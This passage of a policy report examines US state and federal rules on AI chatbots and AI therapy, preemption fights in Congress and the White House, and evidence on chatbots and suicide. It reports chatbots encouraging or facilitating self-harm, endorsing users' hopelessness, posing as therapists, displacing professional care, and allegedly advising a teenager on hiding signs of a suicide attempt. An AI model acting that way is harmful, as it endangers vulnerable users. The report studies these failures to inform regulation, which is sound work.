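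The usual defence is that professionals already answer for the tools they use. A psychologist who relies on a worthless questionnaire cannot blame its publisher. levon003 approves of keeping the professional fully responsible under the act, because this avoids treating a machine as a legal person, and judges the law "pretty good" overall despite its side effects. This defence is fair for a therapist in private practice who picks an app, but much weaker for a hospital employee who did not choose the record system and cannot change its settings. Rhode Island partly recognises this by not holding therapists responsible for a vendor's algorithms. California's legislature went further by proposing, in the bill Padilla's office was promoting (SB 903), to make employers responsible for the tools they impose.

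### Whose jobs the laws protect

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, the official announcement gave its purposes as protecting patients and "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Rinehart, who attributes those words to Pritzker, concludes that the act belongs to a wider pattern of AI laws that mix real safety concerns with economic protectionism. Rinehart prefers Utah's approach.

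Social workers' associations campaigned for the laws in Illinois and Nevada. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the sponsors of SB 903 as the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, an association for behavioural health, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. All of these groups represent people or organisations that could lose work to software.

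The Illinois act does not mention jobs, and its stated purpose is to safeguard people who seek therapy. Any licensing law also limits competition, whatever its sponsors intend, so the benefit to therapists is weak evidence about whether clients benefit. Individual clauses are more informative. A rule against chatbots that invent a licence number protects clients, even if it also helps therapists. The lack of an exception for FDA-reviewed products is harder to defend, because it protects therapists from the competitors with the best evidence behind them. Safety does not easily explain this omission, though careless drafting might.

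Illinois's exemption for clergy and peer supporters also counts against the accusation. They need no therapist's licence and may attract some of the same clients, so a legislature trying mainly to protect therapists' incomes would have had little reason to exempt them. The shortage of therapists weakens the accusation too, at least for now, because professionals with long waiting lists are unlikely to lose their jobs to an app. They may worry more about their employers' choices. SB 903 would have stopped clinics from letting AI decide how urgently a patient needs therapy without a licensed professional's approval. Unions have an obvious interest in such a rule, as do patients whose cases the software wrongly treats as minor.

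### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 903 met several of these objections, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The Assembly had passed it by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate had agreed to the final version by 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The bill took its title and much of its structure from the Illinois act. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have allowed anyone who provides or facilitates psychotherapy to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support and for some further uses that a licensed professional reviewed and approved. It would also have banned advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. Ibarra's *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) described the bill mainly as a ban on advertising combined with new rules for formal care. SB 903 was considerably looser than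 the Illinois act on the points that the act's critics had raised.

| Point in dispute | Illinois act | SB 903 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that communicates therapeutically with patients | Forbidden | Allowed with a professional's review and approval, or if the FDA has approved or cleared the tool for that use and it complies with HIPAA |
| Psychiatrists | Outside the restrictions | Covered, like other professionals |
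| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden | Allowed with a professional's review and approval |
| Consent to AI recording or transcription | In writing | Spoken or written, and documented in the record |
| Tools that an employer requires | No special protection for the clinician | No discipline for faults that come solely from features outside the clinician's control; the employer must ensure lawful deployment |

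SB 903 had its own weakness in relying on health licensing boards for enforcement. A board can discipline a therapist but has less power over a software company, although the bill would have let boards seek injunctions. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903* (2026) warned in May that the cost to the boards was unknown and potentially significant, depending on how many complaints they had to investigate. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the Medical Board was neutral on the July version, while the board that licenses many of the state's therapists took the position "support if amended".

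Critics of therapy bans cannot claim this veto as an endorsement, because LegiScan and GovBuddy record it without giving Newsom's reasons, and governors veto bills over cost, drafting or overlap with existing law as well as over principle. His reasons for vetoing AB 1064 in 2025 concerned children's access to chatbots and do not explain this veto. A general reluctance to regulate AI or to side with unions does not explain it either. He had signed Adam's Law earlier that month, and on the day of the veto he signed SB 947, a bill sponsored by the state's union federation that limits employers' use of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that he also signed limits on using AI to watch or overrule workers.

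In California, Adam's Law limits chatbot therapy for children, but no AI therapy ban covers adults. SB 903 would have restricted AI therapy for adults too.

### Whether chatbot laws repeat the mistakes of social media

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, has focused on the laws for children. In ITIF's paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators responded to the harms of social media with age verification and outright bans, which cut children off from its benefits without targeting its risks, and that they are now doing the same with chatbots. But Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules, and recommends that policymakers address children's conversations about suicide, fund more research and set clear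 standards for licensed AI professional services. That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with a therapy ban that leaves no room for such services.

Ambrose's paper advises against age checks for all users, time limits, content restrictions and making a "scapegoat" of sycophancy. Among the newest laws, New York's second law relies on age checks and bans flattery towards minors, and Adam's Law sets time limits. Ambrose also advises against relying on warning labels, a point on which ITIF and many supporters of tougher laws agree.

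Instead of universal age checks, Ambrose wants Congress to require a "child flag" in the operating systems of phones and computers. A parent could switch it on once, when setting up a device, and any app or website with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not need to collect more personal information. The idea resembles the age signal in California's AB 1043.

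The flag would resolve the main privacy objection to New York's law, but it would protect only children whose parents turned it on. Ambrose's other main remedy, better parental controls, has the same limitation. A teenager whose parents are absent, overworked or unaware of chatbots may need protection more than most, and would get the adult version by default. Adam's Law instead sets the limits by default and lets parents change them. Both California and ITIF leave the final decision to the parent. They disagree about what should happen when a parent does nothing, and California's default is safer for a product that may harm a child.

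The comparison with social media is also less settled than Ambrose suggests. Supporters of the chatbot laws instead conclude from the same history that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. California is still tightening its social media rules. WilmerHale reported that in September 2026 Newsom signed a law replacing the state's code on children's online data with similar but stricter requirements, and another prohibiting addictive features for users under 16. It is too early to know whether those rules work. Because chatbots and social media are very different products, as Ambrose points out, it is also risky to predict from the record of one how age limits would work for the other.

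## The case for federal rules in place of state ones

Ambrose wants Congress to require a child flag in every phone and computer. People who disagree with Ambrose about the rules also want Congress to write them, but they want different kinds of law. The White House, many Senate Republicans and much of the technology industry want a federal law that displaces state AI laws, because they think those laws slow innovation. Others, including the psychologist Abir Aldhalimi, want a federal minimum that every company must meet and any state may exceed.

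If Congress set a single standard that permitted mental health chatbots and overrode stricter state laws, a company that had left Illinois could return. If it set only a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its ban, and the new protections would mostly help people in states that have no chatbot law.

### The patchwork argument

Both groups object that the rules differ from state to state. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) describes state regulation as "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Aldhalimi writes that a company that built a therapeutic chatbot for Utah would have to change it before offering it in Nevada, where the law bars AI from providing professional mental health care.

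State chatbot laws do differ, but companies face far fewer than 50 sets of rules. At least 22 laws exist in 19 states, and legislators have copied much of the wording from one another. A company can also meet many of the disclosure rules by following the strictest. Repeating the disclosure to adults every three hours and to minors every hour would satisfy the timing rules in all eleven states that MultiState compared.

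A therapy ban is harder to accommodate, because a company cannot make an unsupervised therapy chatbot lawful in Illinois by rewording it. The company has to leave the state, as Ash did, or sell something else there. It loses customers, but no state requires it to offer a product that another state forbids. A better argument for a single rule is the cost of finding out what each state requires. That cost is hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers and fewer customers to spread it across.

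Aldhalimi worries at least as much about users. Utah gives people specific protections when they talk to a mental health chatbot, but people in states without such a law may have few or none. Replacing state laws with a federal standard would make protection equal, but would improve it only if the standard were good.

### What the executive order directs

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, a few weeks after Republicans in Congress had made another attempt to block enforcement of state AI laws, which Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described. The order sets a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gives federal officials several tasks:

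- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It must include any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States on the list are to lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their own grants.
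- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law.
- Two White House advisers must draft a federal law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the policy.

The exemption for child safety applies only to the last of these tasks. The advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on data centres or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-protection law, and one could argue that a particular law is not "otherwise lawful" and so does not qualify for the exemption.

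The White House said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That seems to cover most chatbot laws, including Utah's and Tennessee's. A therapy ban is less secure, because it also stops companies from selling honestly labelled products to adults, and the administration could call that excessive regulation. The promise also goes further than the order guarantees, so a later official could drop it without amending the order.

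### Why the order does not void any state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can therefore preempt a state law by statute, either expressly or because the two laws conflict. A federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, if Congress has given it that power. An executive order instructs the president's own officials and cannot by itself cancel a state law. *Executive Order 14365*, a note by the law firm Taft, confirms that the order overturns no existing or proposed state AI law.

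Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge. One argument the order suggests is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California rule on pork sold in the state, although most of the farmers it affected were elsewhere. The chatbot laws likewise apply to services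 offered to a state's own residents and treat local and outside companies alike, so this argument looks hard to win.

The other suggested ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reported that the statement would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as preempted by implication wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and does not bind a court as a regulation might.

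Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would apply poorly to most chatbot laws. The order targets states that make AI models alter truthful outputs, on the theory that this deceives people. A law requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI makes its output more truthful, and Tennessee's law forbids a false claim. The Commerce Department's list may be a greater risk for these laws, because a company could argue that compulsory notices and reports violate the First Amendment.

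### The challenges so far

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not seem to have challenged any state law on chatbots or AI therapy, though it has intervened over two other kinds of law.

The first was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state AI law. That seems inconsistent with the April intervention, though the report may have meant only suits that the government started itself. On 14 May, before any court ruled, Colorado's governor signed a much lighter replacement, which EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the FTC's July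 proposal was still aimed at the old law.

In August the department backed another xAI suit, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban. The ban is arguably consumer protection, so the filing is a reason not to rely too heavily on the White House's promise.

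Aldhalimi sees Colorado as a warning that Utah, New York and Nevada could face similar pressure if the task force considers their safety requirements excessive, and that states may become reluctant to regulate. Colorado's legislators did weaken a broad law on automated decisions because of a lawsuit, without a court judgment. But in the same year they also passed two narrower laws, one on AI and psychotherapy and one on companion chatbots.

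### Congress in 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws and provide federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Members of Congress then worked on several proposals, but none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Latest step | Likely effect on state chatbot and therapy laws |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bill introduced in October 2025 | Would overtake state rules on companion chatbots for minors; would not replace therapy bans for adults |
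| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Released on 4 June | Little, because its three-year preemption covers AI development and not use |
| White House offer | Reported on 10 June | Could suspend all of them for three years |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House on 29 June | Would add a federal minimum; supporters say stronger state laws would survive |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July; sponsor proposed changes in November | Little, because it spares rules for deployers and protections for minors |
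| Four Senate bills on children's safety | Advanced by a committee in August | Depends on negotiations over preemption |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It would mainly affect laws on training data and on the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

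A chatbot law usually governs what a company offers to the public, which the draft leaves to the states. New York's ban on flattering minors is a less clear case. Sycophancy comes largely from training, so a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the ban regulates development. The word "specifically" weakens that argument, since the New York act restricts the features a company provides, not how it builds a model.

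Safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. His comparison is fair, but the draft would have left in place most of the chatbot laws he might have had in mind.

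The White House offer was a greater threat to the state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was negotiating with senators over a package led by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The package would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass age verification requirements, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

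A block that wide would also suspend the therapy bans, unless the final text exempted them. The bills offered in return deal mostly with children online and with digital replicas, so an adult in Illinois would lose the state's restriction on AI therapy without getting a federal rule to replace it. The reported terms did not require Congress to write a proper standard during the three years, though supporters could say that the period is short and that Congress might use it to do so.

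The House, by contrast, passed the KIDS Act without the language preempting state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies wanted. The vote was 267 to 117, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would set minimum standards that states could exceed. All twelve companion chatbot laws already include a disclosure rule, so the federal rule would matter most in states without one.

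A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger protections for children. That could happen even if the bill is a floor, as its supporters say, because a court may still have to decide whether a state rule is stronger than the federal one or merely different, and a company that dislikes the rule has a strong incentive to challenge it.

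Some senators called the House package "toothless". It omitted KOSA's "duty of care", which would require online platforms to treat children's safety as a primary consideration in design. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House package. PYMNTS had reported that Senate negotiators would revisit whether the final legislation should block or replace some state AI laws, so the committee's vote did not settle that question.

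Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the GUARD Act before the executive order. Their bill would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose to all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The ban would leave New York's rules on AI companions for minors with little to regulate, because companies could no longer lawfully offer them to minors. A company could obey both the GUARD Act and a state therapy ban, so the federal act would not automatically displace the state ban.

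The FRONTIER Act is a narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan drew from their June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill spares protections for minors and rules for deployers, the companies that put AI systems into use. Without the exception for minors, California's audits under Adam's Law might have been at risk. However, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and Broadband Breakfast noted that it is unclear what these exceptions would save if courts read "developer" broadly.

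On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. That test would be hard to apply to AI therapy because people disagree about which laws are more protective. Supporters of the Illinois ban think it protects people better than Utah's conditions do, while critics think it leaves people who cannot find a therapist with less help. Congress would have to specify who decides which laws are more protective, and by what measure.

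### The proposal for a federal minimum

Aldhalimi outlines possible minimum federal rules for mental health. They would cover consumer protection, medical devices and health data, where federal agencies already have authority, and leave professional licensing to the states. State bans on AI therapy could then remain, since they reserve therapy for licensed people.

She argues that federal action cannot displace the states' authority over clinical practice. That describes tradition well but overstates the law. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not use its licensing of lawyers to stop a man from preparing patent applications in the state when the federal Patent Office had authorised him to do so. Congress could probably do something similar for AI therapy, but it has usually preferred not to interfere with licensing, and the professions would strongly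 oppose an attempt.

Under her proposal, the rules would depend on what a product does and the context in which people use it. She starts from a voluntary framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, which measures risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. She would make its standards compulsory. She also borrows the four levels of risk in the European Union's AI Act:

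| Level of risk | Aldhalimi's examples |
|---|---|
| Minimal | An app for mindfulness or stress management |
| High | A chatbot that gives therapeutic advice; a tool that delivers a clinical intervention or transcribes therapy sessions |
| Prohibited | A companion chatbot that influences users' emotions by manipulation or deception |

Aldhalimi gives no example for the level between minimal and high. An ordinary companion chatbot that does not manipulate anyone might belong there, so it is unclear how the scheme would treat the kind of product that Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta used. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on health matters, the FTC would handle consumer protection, and the Food and Drug Administration would still review medical devices. A central office would coordinate them.

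Aldhalimi takes her historical example from a federal law that requires insurers that cover mental health care to do so on equal terms with other medical care. Federal and state regulators share its enforcement, and she says that states diverged so much that access to care became uneven. She concludes that a federal framework for AI must not leave the states too much leeway. But a federal minimum that states may exceed gives them leeway by design. It would improve protection in the states that now do least, while companies and clinicians would still face different rules above the minimum.

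That is a reasonable tradeoff if the main concern is people who have no protection. It would disappoint a start-up that wants to comply with one set of rules, so it is unlikely to satisfy people who want federal rules to replace the state laws.

### The reply from the states

The states usually answer that Congress has had the chance to act. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate in Virginia, told States Newsroom that states had no choice but to fill the gap. Congress had passed no general law on chatbots when she said this, and a year later it still has not.

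Days before Trump signed the order, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wrote on social media that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. He added that Congress could in theory, but that it had offered no coherent rules of its own and had only tried to stop the states from acting. That month he also proposed a Florida law that would prevent companies from offering licensed therapy through AI. His objection is strong against the White House's June offer, which would have removed state rules on AI therapy without replacing them, but much weaker against a federal minimum.

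The order has not stopped state legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Republican-led Tennessee, Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa have all passed chatbot laws since Trump signed the order.

The child-safety exemption probably steered some legislators towards bills about minors, as JCOTS found. Strictly, the exemption limits only what the White House may recommend to Congress, but a legislator who feared losing federal money or facing a lawsuit could still see children as the safest subject. Such bills also drew support from both parties and fell within the White House's promise.

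The effect was only partial. Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine passed therapy bans that protect adults, and most of the 2026 companion laws include some duties towards every user. Where legislators narrowed a bill to minors for fear of the order, they chose whom to protect based on political risk.

### The position in December 2026

Congress did little on AI in the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The KIDS Act, like any other pending bill, will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027.

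Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) described the shape of federal action as still unclear and suggested states might move faster. Hakeem Jeffries, expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

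The new majorities make a broad block on state laws unlikely, since it would need Democratic votes. A strong federal minimum is not likely either. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that such a bill would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. Overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. Londono hopes that the need for Republican support will produce a modest law acceptable to both sides.

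New York is preparing to enforce its own rules in the meantime. In November its attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to oversee AI safety and enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The state's ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.

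## Do chatbots contribute to suicide?

Most of the state laws and most of the bills in Congress rest on a belief that chatbots can make suicide more likely. A death that follows months of chatbot use does not prove this, since people may confide in a chatbot because they are already in despair. Chatbots could still raise the risk even though most people who tell one about suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

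A chatbot contributed to a death if the person would have lived longer had the chatbot answered differently or been unavailable. It need not have been the only or main cause. Evidence that a better answer would have saved someone supports crisis protocols and limits on design, but justifying a ban requires evidence that people do better without the product.

The most useful evidence on whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death would be a full record of the conversations, compared with what relatives, friends and clinicians saw at the time. It might show that the person got worse after particular exchanges, or that the chatbot took the place of someone who could have helped. To look for an effect across a whole population, researchers would compare suicide rates between similar people who did and did not use chatbots.

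A randomised trial would be the cleanest comparison, but suicide is too rare for one. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, the expected number of suicides in a four-week trial with 981 participants is less than 0.01. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial of that size in 2025, but it measured loneliness and dependence instead.

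### What chat records can establish

Lawsuits have produced the most vivid evidence. Chat records preserve exactly what a chatbot wrote and when, whereas courts usually have to rely on people's memories of private conversations. In the case of Adam Raine, Fortune (2025) reported that he had mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages with self-harm content. The 377 messages matter most because they suggest that the company's own software repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued. ChatGPT's mentions are harder to interpret, since a reply urging him to call a suicide hotline could count as one.

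OpenAI's lawyers relied on the same record, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They also said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. They argued that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else.

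Both accounts of the record could be accurate. ChatGPT could have increased the danger to Adam even if he was already at risk. The 100 referrals show that one safeguard worked many times but was not enough. The allegation that ChatGPT advised him on concealing the signs of an earlier attempt bears more directly on causation because, if true, the advice may have deprived his family of a chance to step in. Even so, transcripts cannot show what he would have done if he had talked to a safer chatbot or had not used one at all.

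Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often chatbots do harm. Families are more likely to sue when the messages look damning, and lawyers quote the worst of them. Lawsuits also leave out any cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 December.

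The suits that eight states filed in October may provide less evidence about whether chatbots contribute to suicide. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can usually win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the product caused a particular death.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users reportedly harmed psychologically by their chatbot use. One of them died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The study confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Citing the study, JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, reported that the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of such cases and encouraged or facilitated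 it in almost 10%. If those percentages refer to the 69 messages, almost 10% is about seven replies.

These seven replies show that chatbots have encouraged suicidal users, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens among the public. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out records without signs of delusion. About nine in ten of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on a larger set of 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which involved delusions, but it cannot provide a rate either because it has no comparison group of people who used chatbots without harm.

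### OpenAI's estimate and what it implies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so the estimate came to about 1.2 million people a week.

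The estimate is rough. OpenAI warned that it might change materially and that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Because the condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms could substantially inflate the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, they would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million, unless OpenAI had corrected for the error. The system may also have missed people who hinted at their intentions.

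With so many users, some deaths are certain to follow ChatGPT use even if it has no effect on suicide. The assumed rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year gives a sense of the scale:

- 800,000,000 users × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year.
- 80,000 deaths ÷ 52 weeks = about 1,500 deaths a week.

ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, so the true number could be much higher or lower. A tenth of the assumed rate would still give 8,000 a year.

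The lawsuits concern people who discussed suicide with a chatbot, not all users, and this group is presumably at greater risk than average to begin with. If the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate died by suicide at ten times the assumed rate, about 1,200 would die within a year even if ChatGPT contributed to none of the deaths. A few dozen deaths after such conversations therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raised the risk.

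The calculation also cannot show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among all its users by 1%, there would be 800 more or 800 fewer deaths a year, and nobody could detect either change by counting lawsuits.

### How chatbots answer people in distress

Tests avoid some of these problems because researchers control what the simulated user writes. Most of the lawsuits allege that a chatbot contributed to a death by giving dangerous or inadequate answers, and tests can show whether a chatbot gives such answers. However, they cannot show how a real person would react.

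*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes two tests from 2025 that shaped the early debate. In one, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, gave several models 30 hypothetical questions about suicide with different levels of risk. The models consistently avoided answering the high-risk questions directly, but their answers did not become more cautious as the risk increased. In the other, a Stanford team led by Jared Moore wrote short descriptions of people with common mental health symptoms. The models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of them on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists.

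Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, and both examined answers to single messages. Later researchers have simulated whole conversations.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each referral to outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all the referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. On this evidence, the leading chatbots already do what New York and California require when a user first expresses suicidal thoughts.

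The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. On average, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through 9.94 of the ten refusals and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide prevention courses teach volunteers to do the opposite. When the chatbots urged the user to seek help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of replies.

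It is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. One that repeats a phone number ten times may drive a user away. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, but seldom recommended outside help. Whether that would satisfy Oregon's requirement for "additional intervention" depends on what the operator and its clinical advisers consider good practice. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less, so legislators cannot assume that newer versions are safer in this respect. The team tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

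A referral is also weak evidence that the rest of the conversation was safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public versions of six products between May and July 2026. Researchers from a Singapore government agency and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had a language model play six characters who were either thinking about suicide or planning it, among them teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Across 960 conversations of 20 turns each, a second model labelled harmful behaviours, including endorsing hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care and encouraging the person to act.

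| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced at least one harmful response in nearly half of their conversations. The companion apps' responses got worse when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, and these apps referred users to crisis help far less often than the general-purpose chatbots. Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe answer. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but its rate of serious harm was similar to that of the companion apps.

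These results support treating companion products as a greater risk, but a law limited to such products would not cover at least one general-purpose chatbot with a similar record, Grok. The Therapist character's result also supports the rules against chatbots posing as therapists.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps between products. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the labelling, including for GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. The characters were also written for Singapore, and some used its local variety of English, which models trained mainly on American text may handle differently.

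### Why long conversations are harder

People sometimes reveal a crisis gradually, over several messages. To study this, Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute designed nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, with help from three experienced mental health support workers. In each, a user asked a chatbot for help with everyday tasks and mentioned five signs of distress in passing. No single sign was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they were worrying. The researchers either put all five in one message at the 21st turn or spread them through the same conversation. The support workers set the standard for a good response.

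Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the signs came together, but only 3% to 6% of the time when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, meeting it 68% to 97% of the time when the signs came together and 59% to 87% of the time when they were spread out. Both versions contained the same information, so its arrangement accounts for the difference.

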